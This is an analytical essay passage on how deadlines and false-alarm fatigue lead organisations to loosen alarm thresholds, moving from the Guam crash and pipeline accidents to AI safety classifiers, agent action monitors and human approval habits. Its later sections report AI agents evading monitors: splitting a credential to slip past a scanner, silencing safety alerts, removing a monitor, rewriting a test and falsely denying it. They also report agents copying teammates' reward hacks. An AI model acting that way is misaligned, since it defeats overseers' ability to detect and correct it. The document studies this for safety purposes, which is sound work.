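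The table probably understates the role of production pressure. After an accident, it is safer for a manager to admit being tired of false alarms than to admit putting production first. The two motives can also be hard to separate. Press reports after the Tempe crash described a push at Uber to give its new chief executive a smooth demonstration ride. If those reports are right, the false alarms were a nuisance largely because they threatened a deadline. On an oil rig, a false alarm at 3 a.m. also leaves the next day's shift tired.

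The cases differ more in why people made the decisions than in how. FAA staff did not document the change at Guam. Enbridge's shift leader relied on an unapproved draft. At Milford Haven, nobody had assessed the modification to the plant, and federal investigators criticised Uber's procedures for assessing safety risks. In each of these four cases, people changed a system without first finding out what the change could do, so none of the changes was tuning. Changes made only to escape false alarms were not erosion either, because erosion relieves pressure.

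### What accident reports leave out

Accident investigators see only the silenced alarms that came before an accident. Suppose 1,000 plants each have an alarm that usually goes off falsely, and 300 of them switch it off. If one in 100 of those 300 then has an accident that the alarm would have prevented, investigators will write three reports about silenced alarms. Nobody will write about the 297 plants that silenced theirs without harm, or the 700 that left theirs on. The three reports can show how a silenced alarm leads to an accident, but not how often it does, or how the 300 plants differed from the 700.

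The sample can also misrepresent why people loosen alarms. If a plant loosens an alarm to meet a deadline and restores it two months later, an accident can expose the change only during those two months. Guam's warning was inhibited for about 30 months. Even if the two kinds of loosening began equally often and were equally dangerous, investigators would find the long-lasting kind about 15 times as often. So the three nuisance cases in the table do not show that nuisance is the more common cause. They may reflect only that people rarely undo a change made to stop an annoyance, whereas some changes made for a deadline end when the deadline passes.

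To avoid this problem, researchers have to examine alarms at many sites, whether or not those sites have had an accident. The FAA did something close to this after the Guam crash, when it tested the altitude warning at every US facility where it was in service. According to the NTSB, the FAA announced within ten days of the crash that the software worked properly at all but two of the 192 facilities. The FAA had taken the warning out of service at another facility, in Aspen, Colorado, because the mountains caused many false alerts.

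Closer checks found more faults:

| Check | What it found |
|---|---|
| Tests at all 192 facilities with the warning in service | Two not working properly |
| Test flights at 23 sites | A previously unknown inhibited area at Florence, South Carolina |
| Survey of ten representative sites | Wrong altitudes at three facilities, two of them by hundreds of feet |
| Investigation of a crash near Houston in January 1998 | A warning set to 100 feet instead of 402 |

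The Houston error is especially notable because the FAA had recertified every site a few months earlier. Most of these faults appear to have been mistakes, such as the wrong altitudes, which the FAA blamed on confusing documentation. Only Guam and Aspen, about 1% of sites, were clear cases of deliberate silencing because of false alarms. The FAA said it had notified pilots about Aspen, but nobody could find the Guam notice mentioned in the 1995 evaluation.

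Palm Springs, in California, also had numerous low-altitude alarms but kept its warning in service. A site that keeps a bad alarm running would never appear in an accident report. The FAA's checks show that deliberate silencing was rare in this one system, although 1% is a lower limit because the first round of tests missed so much. The FAA did not compare the sites' staffing or traffic, so its checks cannot show whether busy sites silenced alarms more often.

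Many industrial plants already hold the data for a better test. Modern control systems can log each change to an alarm limit and each silenced alarm, with the time and the user. Researchers could combine these logs from several dozen plants with records of production targets and staffing, then compare the weeks before a deadline with ordinary weeks. They would also need to count the alarms in each week, because a plant running at full capacity may well produce more false alarms, and operators might silence alarms for that reason rather than because of the deadline.

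### Alarm standards and change control

The best-known industry guidance on managing alarms is EEMUA 191, from a British-based association of equipment users; the American standard ISA-18.2; and the closely related international standard IEC 62682. They treat an alarm as a call for an operator to act within a limited time, so a condition that requires no action should not have an alarm.

They include benchmarks for how many alarms one operator can handle:

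| Measure | Typical benchmark |
|---|---|
| Alarms in normal running | About 6 an hour is very likely acceptable, and about 12 is the most an operator can manage |
| Alarms in the first 10 minutes after a major upset | Fewer than 10 is manageable, 20 to 100 is hard to cope with, and more than 100 is excessive |
| Ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Less than about 1% |
| Alarms by priority | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high |

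The operators at Milford Haven faced about 25 times as many alarms as the benchmark for an upset allows. After the crash, Guam had 18 nuisance alarms a day, which would be a light load for a plant operator, who could expect 144 a day at the acceptable rate. The comparison suggests that the FAA could have asked its staff at Guam to tolerate the nuisance alarms while engineers worked on the problem, although a controller's work is different and alarms that are nearly always false damage trust out of proportion to their number.

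The standards handle changes to alarm limits through change control. For each alarm, a plant records the limit, the danger the alarm warns of, what the operator should do and how much time there is to do it. Changing a limit requires review and authorisation, and the plant records the reason. Staff also periodically compare the limits in the control system with the approved list, which can catch informal changes. An operator can shelve an alarm only for a set time, and the next shift can see a list of all shelved alarms.

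In the Guam case, rules like these would have required staff to write down why they were inhibiting the warning and what it would no longer detect. The temporary change would have had an end date, and whoever installed the new software in 1996 would have had to justify keeping the old setting.

The benchmarks alone would not have helped. From 1995 to 1997, Guam's altitude warning would have met every target for a low alarm rate, because it covered almost no airspace. A plant manager who has to cut alarms to six an hour can repair faulty sensors or raise limits until the alarms stop. Both look the same on a monthly chart of alarm rates. Adopting the benchmarks without the change control therefore gives managers a new reason to loosen alarms.

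There is little evidence that the standards prevent accidents. Plants that adopt them often report far fewer alarms, but the number would also fall if a plant deleted alarms it needed. A convincing study would test whether operators caught real problems in time more often after a plant adopted a standard than before, ideally comparing it with similar plants that had not yet adopted one.

In a 2007 guideline cited by the NTSB, the American Petroleum Institute warned that too many leak alarms would damage the system's credibility and could make operators complacent. It also advised operators to evaluate each alarm individually rather than assume it had the same cause as earlier ones. Enbridge's staff made that assumption three years later. Their procedures also did not require them to rule out a leak before accepting a harmless explanation, although a leak would do far more damage than an unnecessary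 shutdown.

After the Guam crash, the FAA introduced regular tests of the altitude warning and central control over changes to its software. A few months before the crash, because of the taped-over speaker, it had also ordered supervisors to check the speakers at the start of each shift. Yet these measures did not ensure that its managers knew which alarms worked. The audible warning at Guam sounded in the radar centre but not in the airport's control tower. On September 29, 1999, an FAA representative told the NTSB that the tower was receiving it. About two weeks later the FAA confirmed that it was not, and on October 24, more than two years after the crash, it reconfigured the system so that the alarm would sound in both places.

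## AI safety monitors under operational pressure

Unlike the false alarms at Guam, which annoyed controllers, a false alarm from an AI company's safety monitor may turn away a paying customer, so the company has a commercial reason to want fewer alerts. Misses can also be far more serious, because some of these monitors exist to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. AI companies have published figures on both kinds of error, although most come from their own tests of their products.

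### Classifiers and action monitors

The two main kinds of AI safety monitor are classifiers, which score conversations with users, and action monitors, which check what AI agents do. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the classifiers used by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They are mainly meant to defeat jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving information it would normally withhold. Staff write a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generates examples of each, and smaller models learn to tell them apart. One classifier checks each request. Another reads the answer as the main model writes it and, after every token, estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If the estimate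 exceeds the threshold, the answer is cut off.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an action monitor for the company's programming agent. The agent can read files and edit those in the current project without a check. Before it does anything riskier, such as deleting data outside the project or sending data to a website, a classifier compares the command with what the user asked for. The classifier does not see the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to win approval. A quick first stage blocks when in doubt, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flagged.

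How much a false alarm disrupts a user's work depends on what happens after the flag. In Claude Code, the agent usually finds another way to do the task, and a person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, similarly has to stop after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. For conversations, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company may send a flagged request to a weaker model, so the user still gets an answer. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the company may also limit a customer's access while it reviews suspicious activity, which would disrupt a legitimate security researcher's work much more.

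### Refusals, computing and reviewer time

Sharma and colleagues required from the start that their classifiers use little computing power and rarely refuse legitimate users. An early prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks, but it refused far more requests than later versions. An improved version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of real requests and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. That is 3,800 more refusals per million requests, and presumably nearly all of the refused requests were harmless, since few people ask for help with chemical weapons.

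Those costs limited how widely Anthropic could use the system, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The replacement described in the paper starts with a probe, a simple formula applied to internal states that the model already computes. The probe checks every exchange with almost no extra computation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a more compute-intensive classifier, which helps decide whether to refuse. The probe can have a low threshold because a false alarm at that stage leads to a second automated check instead of a refusal.

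Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems:

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

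The computing requirements are given relative to the older classifiers, not to the model they monitor. If the older classifiers needed about 24% as much computing as the model, the newest system needs less than 1%.

The refusal rate fell by less than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but in their own comparison the older system refused only 0.073%. The evidence about misses is also weak, because testers found just one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the newest system. At the older system's rate, they would have found between three and four on average, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

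Even so, Anthropic's engineers found a better response to cost than raising the threshold. For most comparisons, they set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in a public collection, then looked for designs that missed less. As with outbreak detection in China, a better method reduced misses without adding false alarms.

Monitoring AI agents can take much more computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring system for the company's research, in which detectors read a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. With a fixed supply of computing, that would leave about a sixth less for research. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute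 cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not bill customers for the extra cost. OpenAI would therefore keep any savings from monitoring less.

The simplest way to cut monitoring costs would be to leave some work unmonitored, as TD Bank did with most of its transactions. OpenAI used to focus its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run in which models used tools. It describes this as a judgement about risk and does not mention cost. It extended the monitoring after its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

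The new system also puts pressure on people's time. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The census clerks were told to do the opposite with inconclusive cases, which was to pass them and move on. OpenAI's rule also reverses the burden of proof that NASA's managers imposed before the Challenger launch.

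A time limit does not guarantee a careful decision. Enbridge had a ten-minute rule, and its staff found harmless explanations that let them keep pumping. Researchers who want their training run to continue have a similar motive, though the safety and security teams are there to challenge them. OpenAI does not report how many of these alerts it has had or how many led to a pause.

### Release dates and the biology classifier

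Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost every question about biology and sent it to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company believed Fable 5 could give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The wish to release soon therefore led to more alerts rather than fewer, because a classifier that can block nearly everything is quicker to build than a precise one. The classifier also sent harmless questions about people's health or studies to the weaker model.

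The same hurry had a different effect on the safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier AI models. According to Anthropic's explanation, reproduced in Willison (2026), users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes time. To release the model quickly, Anthropic chose narrower safeguards that users could not see, which also produced very few false alarms. After complaints, the company made them visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". It also warned users to expect more false alarms while it refined them (Fortune, 2026). The narrower safeguards may have missed more of the requests they were meant to catch, but Anthropic gave no figures.

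We know only roughly how often the classifiers affected ordinary users. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that, at launch, Anthropic said Fable 5 would switch to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions. That figure covers cybersecurity and chemistry as well as biology.

In August, Anthropic relaxed the biology classifier. It rewrote the constitution to allow more harmless uses, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Fable 5 could answer many more questions about symptoms and laboratory results, while the classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and the design of molecules.

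The 85% fall in blocked requests does not measure how much protection was lost. If 10 of every 100,000 blocked requests had been harmful, the new classifier could let all ten through and the number of blocked requests would still fall by about 85%. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier would "generally trigger" for harmful content and for professional research with dangerous uses, but it does not give a miss rate. It attributes the fall to a classifier that separates harmless requests from risky ones more accurately. Its diagram also shows the boundary moving through a "safety margin" of very likely harmless requests that it had blocked as a precaution.

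This was at least partly a loosening, and the company did much of what tuning requires. It tested for misses, asked outside experts for advice, and published the change and its reasons. But the company, which has an interest in satisfied users, made the final decision, and without a miss rate, outsiders cannot tell whether the added misses were acceptable.

### Measured misses in Claude Code

For its programming agent, Anthropic did publish what the monitor misses. The figures show what the second stage gains and loses:

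| Monitor | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Simulated data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents about 810 false blocks in every 10,000 harmless actions, but it lets through about another 10% of the dangerous ones. If 1 in 1,000 of the actions that reach the classifier were dangerous (an invented base rate), the company would avoid about 780 false blocks for each additional miss.

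The exchange is not clearly a good one. The agent usually recovers from a false block by itself, so 780 false blocks may do less harm than one deleted database. The bigger problem is that an agent must stop and wait for a person once it reaches the limit of 20 blocks. That would happen after about 235 harmless actions with the first stage alone, compared with about 5,000 with both stages.

The second stage is a good example of tuning because Anthropic measured both sides of the trade-off, although its data included only 52 real dangerous actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. The company says the monitor is a clear improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve every command themselves.

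### Approving without reading

Few users seem to be that careful. Anthropic first reported that people approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate is not a fault in itself. Users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent asked them to approve, so they evidently read some of what it shows them.

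Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to find out whether people would notice a dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while the automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The monitor blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused six that the monitor allowed.

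Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This resembles alert fatigue among hospital staff, but it developed within a single session. Part of the drop may have occurred because testers who clicked through quickly saw more prompts in the same time and so were more likely to reach 50.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Developers might check commands more carefully when their own work is at risk, or less carefully when a deadline is near. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make automated approval the default. But the testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and they could have caught four times as many and still done much worse than the monitor.

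Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated approval. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen differently for different kinds of task. The percentages also don't measure how common serious harm is overall, because they cover only flagged sessions.

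By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule to approve certain commands without a prompt, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules allowed any program in Python or another language, which lets through almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off.

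Experience seems to make people more willing to skip approval. The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. According to Resilient Cyber, the share rises to over 40% by the time a user has completed about 750 sessions. Experienced users may have become careless or learned which tasks the agent can do safely.

OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority had approved every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed a command that started another agent with its restrictions switched off.

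Trębacz and colleagues blame frustration, tiredness and a lack of expertise, but they also describe a loss of output, because an agent that stops for approval every few minutes cannot do long tasks in the background. Nuisance and operational pressure therefore both encourage people to remove the prompts. Neither company reports whether users approve commands faster, or write more standing rules, shortly before a deadline. Both could check by comparing the times in their records with the release dates of public software projects.

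OpenAI, like Anthropic, responded by letting software do most of the approving. In an example based on OpenAI's internal use, an agent takes 10,000 actions, 720 of which would have needed a person's approval. The automated reviewer refuses seven of these 720. The agent finds a safer method for four of the refused actions, which leaves three for the user.

Automated reviewers do not get tired, and Anthropic's monitor blocked about the same share of dangerous commands however long the session lasted. But OpenAI judged its reviewer's usability partly by how often it approved commands that users had approved, and some of those users had probably not read the commands. A reviewer adjusted to agree with these users could approve commands that a careful user would reject. To guard against this, OpenAI tested the reviewer's safety separately, and it refused 90.3% of simulated actions that went dangerously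 beyond what the user wanted.

### Stricter monitoring under pressure

Pressure has also led AI companies to monitor more. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The approach of the London Olympics had also led to more staff. Anthropic can adjust the safety margin of each classifier, and it set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

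Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on Fable 5. It had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around the safeguards and use the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew the model for everyone. It then trained a stricter classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them.

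The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic says that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that the technique involved only routine defensive work. If so, the stricter classifier prevented little harm, and it may have benefited the company mainly by getting its product back on the market. When a regulator can stop sales, a company that wants to release a model can end up setting its monitors to flag too much.

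OpenAI tightened its monitoring after problems with a model designed to work alone for long periods. In one case, a security scanner blocked the model for including a login credential in its code, so the model split the credential in two to keep the scanner from recognising it. OpenAI suspended internal use of the model and built a new monitor for it that reads a whole session rather than one action at a time. An OpenAI employee, quoted in a commentary on the blog thezvi, wrote that the company had taken down "a well loved system" and that this had somewhat slowed its own work.

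Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of its unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and says it has since adjusted it to interrupt users less "without weakening the safeguards", but gives no figures to support that claim. The commentary's objection is that OpenAI resumed using a model that still tried to get around its restrictions, and that OpenAI relied largely on the monitor to catch those attempts. If that is right, any loosening of the monitor matters more than it would with a better-behaved model.

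OpenAI was willing to accept delay and expense after the Hugging Face break-in. For two weeks, it paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this in August 2026, its largest planned training run was still on hold. Experts cited by Fortune (2026) estimated that the computing for the investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million.

Most of these examples followed a failure that the company could not ignore. They fit the pattern of slow loosening between accidents and abrupt tightening afterwards, but they would look the same if the companies had never loosened anything between accidents. They are therefore better evidence of how companies respond to visible failures than of what companies do when misses stay hidden.

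Competition could weaken safeguards even without a deadline. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote in its updated safety framework that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." One argument for this is that if a criminal can get the same help elsewhere, a miss by OpenAI does less additional harm, so the best threshold would produce fewer alerts. But each company could cite another's lower standards until all had loosened their safeguards without measuring what they missed.

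### Meta's threshold for banning advertisers

Advertising shows more directly how revenue can shape a threshold. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* includes a November 2025 Reuters investigation based on internal Meta documents. Meta had projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion.

Fortune (2025), citing Reuters, reports that Meta banned advertisers only if it was at least 95% certain that they were committing fraud. Meta often let advertisers below that threshold continue, sometimes charging them higher fees. If Meta could only ban an advertiser or do nothing, a 95% threshold would be best when banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as letting a fraudulent one continue. A radiologist who orders more tests once the chance of cancer reaches 5% makes the opposite judgement, that a missed cancer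 is 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

The higher fees complicate this comparison. They could discourage fraud by making it less profitable, and they would cost an honest advertiser less than a ban. But they also brought Meta more money from advertisers it suspected of fraud. When Meta misses a fraudulent advertiser, the people who are cheated bear most of the losses, whereas Meta loses income from every ban, whether or not the advertiser is honest.

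Meta also capped the revenue it was willing to lose by acting against suspicious advertisers at 0.15% of its total, about $135 million. If scams and banned goods still brought in about 10% of revenue, Meta could give up less than one sixtieth of that income under the cap. Meta told Which? that it fights fraud aggressively and that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by more than half in 15 months. It called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". But even if the true share were 2%, the cap would let Meta give up less than a tenth of the income.

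The limit works much like U.S. Bank's caps on alerts, except that it restricts lost revenue instead of staff time. Both organisations decided how much enforcement they would pay for without basing that amount on the harm they would miss. AI companies also lose money when they refuse legitimate users, but a user who seeks help with a weapon brings in almost no revenue. AI companies therefore have less to gain than Meta did from keeping harmful customers, and their main commercial reason to loosen a classifier is to keep harmless ones.

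### What AI companies disclose

None of the AI companies' accounts discussed here describes raising an alert threshold to meet a deadline. In the closest case, speed influenced how narrow and how visible the hidden safeguards on Fable 5 were. The lack of such accounts is weak evidence that these changes do not happen, because each company chose what to publish. An investigation revealed U.S. Bank's caps, and internal documents obtained by reporters revealed Meta's threshold.

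The companies disclose some results but little about how they run their monitors from day to day. Cunningham and colleagues give a refusal rate for one month of real traffic. OpenAI gives a target time for responding to urgent alerts but not its actual response times. None of the accounts includes a history of threshold changes, the number of people who review flags, or the share they dismiss.

Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret, since an attacker who knew exactly what a classifier blocks could try to write requests it would miss. But a company could publish the date and reason for each change to the classifier, and the refusal and miss rates before and after, without revealing which requests get through. Researchers could then check whether miss rates rise after changes made shortly before a release.

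Outsiders can also measure misses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Claude Code's monitor and shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the monitor. Apollo retested it with attacks Anthropic had not seen. The monitor caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If Apollo ran the same test after every later change, it could show whether the monitor was getting weaker, even if Anthropic never disclosed the threshold.

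## How AI safety monitors differ from other monitoring

AI companies have not described raising a threshold to meet a deadline, so the case that pressure loosens their monitors rests partly on comparison with hospitals, banks and industrial plants. How well that comparison holds depends on the four premises of the argument about pressure:

| Premise | How it applies to AI safety monitors |
|---|---|
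| The people who handle alerts, or their managers, can loosen the monitor | Stronger, because a small team can change it for all users at once and AI agents have sometimes weakened it themselves |
| Pressure makes each alert more costly | Weaker for reviewers' time, stronger for lost sales and interrupted work |
| Misses are rare, late and hard to see | Stronger for conversations, weaker for agents on the company's own systems |
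| Each loosening invites the next | Uncertain, because a company can easily reverse a change but AI agents copy one another |

### Who can change the monitor

An AI company runs its classifier centrally, so the few engineers who maintain it can change the threshold for every user in one update. By contrast, a hospital that sets its sepsis threshold too high endangers only its own patients. The small adjustments by busy staff that Rasmussen blamed for drift therefore matter less in AI monitoring than a few decisions that each affect all traffic.

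Changing a monitor's rules is also becoming quicker. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, a traditional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples, and changing its policy usually means retraining it. The newer gpt-oss-safeguard instead reads a written policy and applies it to each case. A manager could loosen such a monitor by editing a sentence, and an auditor who checked only for changes to a numerical threshold would miss the edit.

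An AI agent that writes code for the company that built it can sometimes edit the software that monitors it, whereas a bank's customers cannot edit the bank's monitoring software. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two cases at OpenAI, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* dates to October 3 and 6. In the first, a researcher had told an agent not to post messages in Slack, a workplace chat program. The agent initially concluded that this did not apply to automatic safety alerts, and a second agent working under it agreed. The first agent then changed its decision and told the second to suppress the alerts, which it did by emptying the lists of people who received them. The monitor kept recording its findings but no longer alerted anyone.

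In the second case, an agent was copying code and had instructions never to disable the monitor. When it passed the job to another agent, it softened the instruction to keeping the monitor "as appropriate", and both agents treated that as permission to remove it. They also replaced an automated test that required the monitor to be present with one that required it to be absent. When the user asked whether the agent had removed the monitor, it falsely denied it.

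Neither account mentions a deadline or a long queue of alerts, so these cases are not evidence about operational pressure. They do show that the first premise can also apply to the monitored party. OpenAI has no satisfying explanation and is testing whether its models tend to evade monitoring or fail to understand why it matters. Clearer instructions might fix a lack of understanding, but a tendency to evade monitoring would require monitors that agents cannot edit.

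### What an alert costs when a model reviews it first

In the worked example of 100,000 cases a day, the lower threshold produces about 1,009 alerts and requires 21 reviewers. If another model read every alert first and dismissed 95% of the false alarms, but also 10% of the true alerts, people would receive about 58 alerts a day, 8 of them justified. That is a little over one person's work. The higher threshold without automated review leaves 106 alerts and catches only 6 harmful cases. With a competent automated reviewer, a staff shortage is therefore a much weaker reason to raise the threshold.

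However, the automated reviewer also has a threshold. If the company adjusted it to dismiss 98% of the false alarms, and it also dismissed 35% of the true alerts, people would receive about 26 alerts and catch 6 harmful cases. Protection would fall to the level of the higher threshold even though nobody had changed the original monitor.

With automated review, a company spends money on computing instead of wages. It can often add computing faster than it can train reviewers, but the cost can still be large, judging by OpenAI's 20% estimate for its research.

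Automated review also doesn't help a legitimate customer whose request the system still refuses, or an engineer whose agent it still stops. Blockchain News reports that OpenAI planned to move towards evaluating high-risk actions before they run, instead of flagging them afterwards. That is safer when the harm is irreversible, but a false alarm then holds up the work instead of just adding an item to a reviewer's list. An engineer with a deadline has more reason to complain about a block than a flag, so the pressure to loosen thresholds may grow as monitors become better at preventing harm.

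### How visible misses are

The third premise is at least as strong for conversation monitors as for money-laundering monitors, because in both cases a miss may never be discovered. It is weaker for monitors of agents that work on the company's own computers, because somebody will probably notice a deleted database and can trace the command that deleted it.

Complete logs give AI companies an advantage over most other organisations. Before raising a threshold, a company that keeps its traffic can re-score last month's cases and list the ones that would no longer trigger an alert. After the change, it can keep applying the old threshold in the background and have someone review a sample of the cases that only the old threshold flags.

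But the logs can have gaps. Help Net Security reports several cases in which an OpenAI agent launched new work with monitoring turned off, so the company still monitored the agent but not the work it had started. Some customers also forbid companies from storing conversations, which means the companies cannot re-score them later. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the programme behind America.gov, a US government website with an AI chatbot, requires zero data retention.

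Re-scoring old traffic also underestimates how much a looser threshold will miss if people adapt to it. Someone who knows that a classifier blocks a certain kind of request has little reason to send one, so such requests are scarce in the old traffic. More will arrive once the company loosens the classifier and people find out. Banking is therefore a better comparison than sepsis monitoring, because money launderers, unlike patients, adapt to thresholds. AI agents might adapt too, since OpenAI's can read the documentation of their own safeguards, according to Blockchain News.

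Even with a complete log, somebody has to decide which cases were harmful. Doctors can usually tell afterwards whether a patient had sepsis, but a student and a poisoner can ask about toxins in the same words. Two careful reviewers may therefore label the question differently, and a company under pressure can reduce the number of misses it records by adopting the more lenient label.

### Whether loosening spreads

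Organisations that give up their reviewers find it hard to hire them back, which is one reason to expect repeated loosening. But an AI company can restore an old threshold without hiring 19 people, if it still has the computing power to examine the extra alerts. This weakens the fourth premise, although users who have grown used to fewer refusals would object to the stricter threshold.

Loosening could also spread by example, as it did at NASA after engineers first accepted damage to the O-rings. The closest evidence for AI comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. In the main task, each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions prohibited agents from tailoring their code to the test and required them to report a task they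 could not complete. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' work, which in most experiments labelled each submission "accepted" or "rejected".

These results come from separate experiments with one OpenAI model:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
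| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and an honest teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

The labels affected what agents did even when the code was identical, which suggests that agents treated acceptance as permission. Many agents also copied cheats labelled "rejected", so they were learning the method as well. If agents handle alerts the same way, a company that finds a wrongly cleared alert should remove it from any record other agents read, because marking it as a mistake may not be enough, although Vaid did not test removal.

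Cheating did not spread in every case. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds after a single planted agent began it, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Agents that took over with only written notes from an agent that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat in 39% of cases, not much more than the 32% among agents that started with an empty record.

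The agents in these experiments were also solving programming problems, not reviewing alerts or configuring a monitor, and nobody varied their workload or gave them a deadline. They could pass the faulty test only by cheating, whereas a reviewer can clear an alert honestly. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat. The results make it plausible that AI reviewers would copy one another's shortcuts, but they are not evidence that one loosened threshold leads to another.

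Real incidents also leave it unclear whether AI agents pick up bad behaviour from one another. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that bad behaviour seemed to spread between agents through a message board, but that the agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. A more direct experiment would give AI reviewers a queue of alerts with known answers and show some of them a colleague's record of clearing alerts unread. Researchers could also vary the length of the queue to separate the effect of pressure from the effect of the colleague's example.

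### How many checks it takes to find a miss

Vaid had language models read a random 10% of the unflagged submissions to find cheating that the automated detector had missed. Random checks like this are a form of below-threshold testing. They are practical where cheating is common but much less useful when harm is rare.

Suppose that a share r of the unflagged cases is harmful. The chance that n random checks find none of them is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r × n is about 3. If n checks find no harm, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below about:

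3 / n

At the higher threshold in the worked example, the monitor misses 4 harmful cases a day among roughly 100,000 without an alert. To rule out a rate that high, the company would need 3 / 0.00004, or 75,000, checks that find no harm, spread over a month or more of traffic. At ten minutes each, the checks would take 12,500 hours, or about six years of one person's work. Even if the monitor were still at its lower threshold, where it misses one case a day, 75,000 checks would find at least one harmful case slightly more than half the time.

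A model could do the checks with little human work. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless cases, it would send people about 75 false reports, which one person could read in under two days. Missing harmful cases would be a bigger problem. If the model recognised only half of them, twice as many checks would be needed, and if it missed the same kinds of harm as the monitor, it could find nothing however many cases it read.

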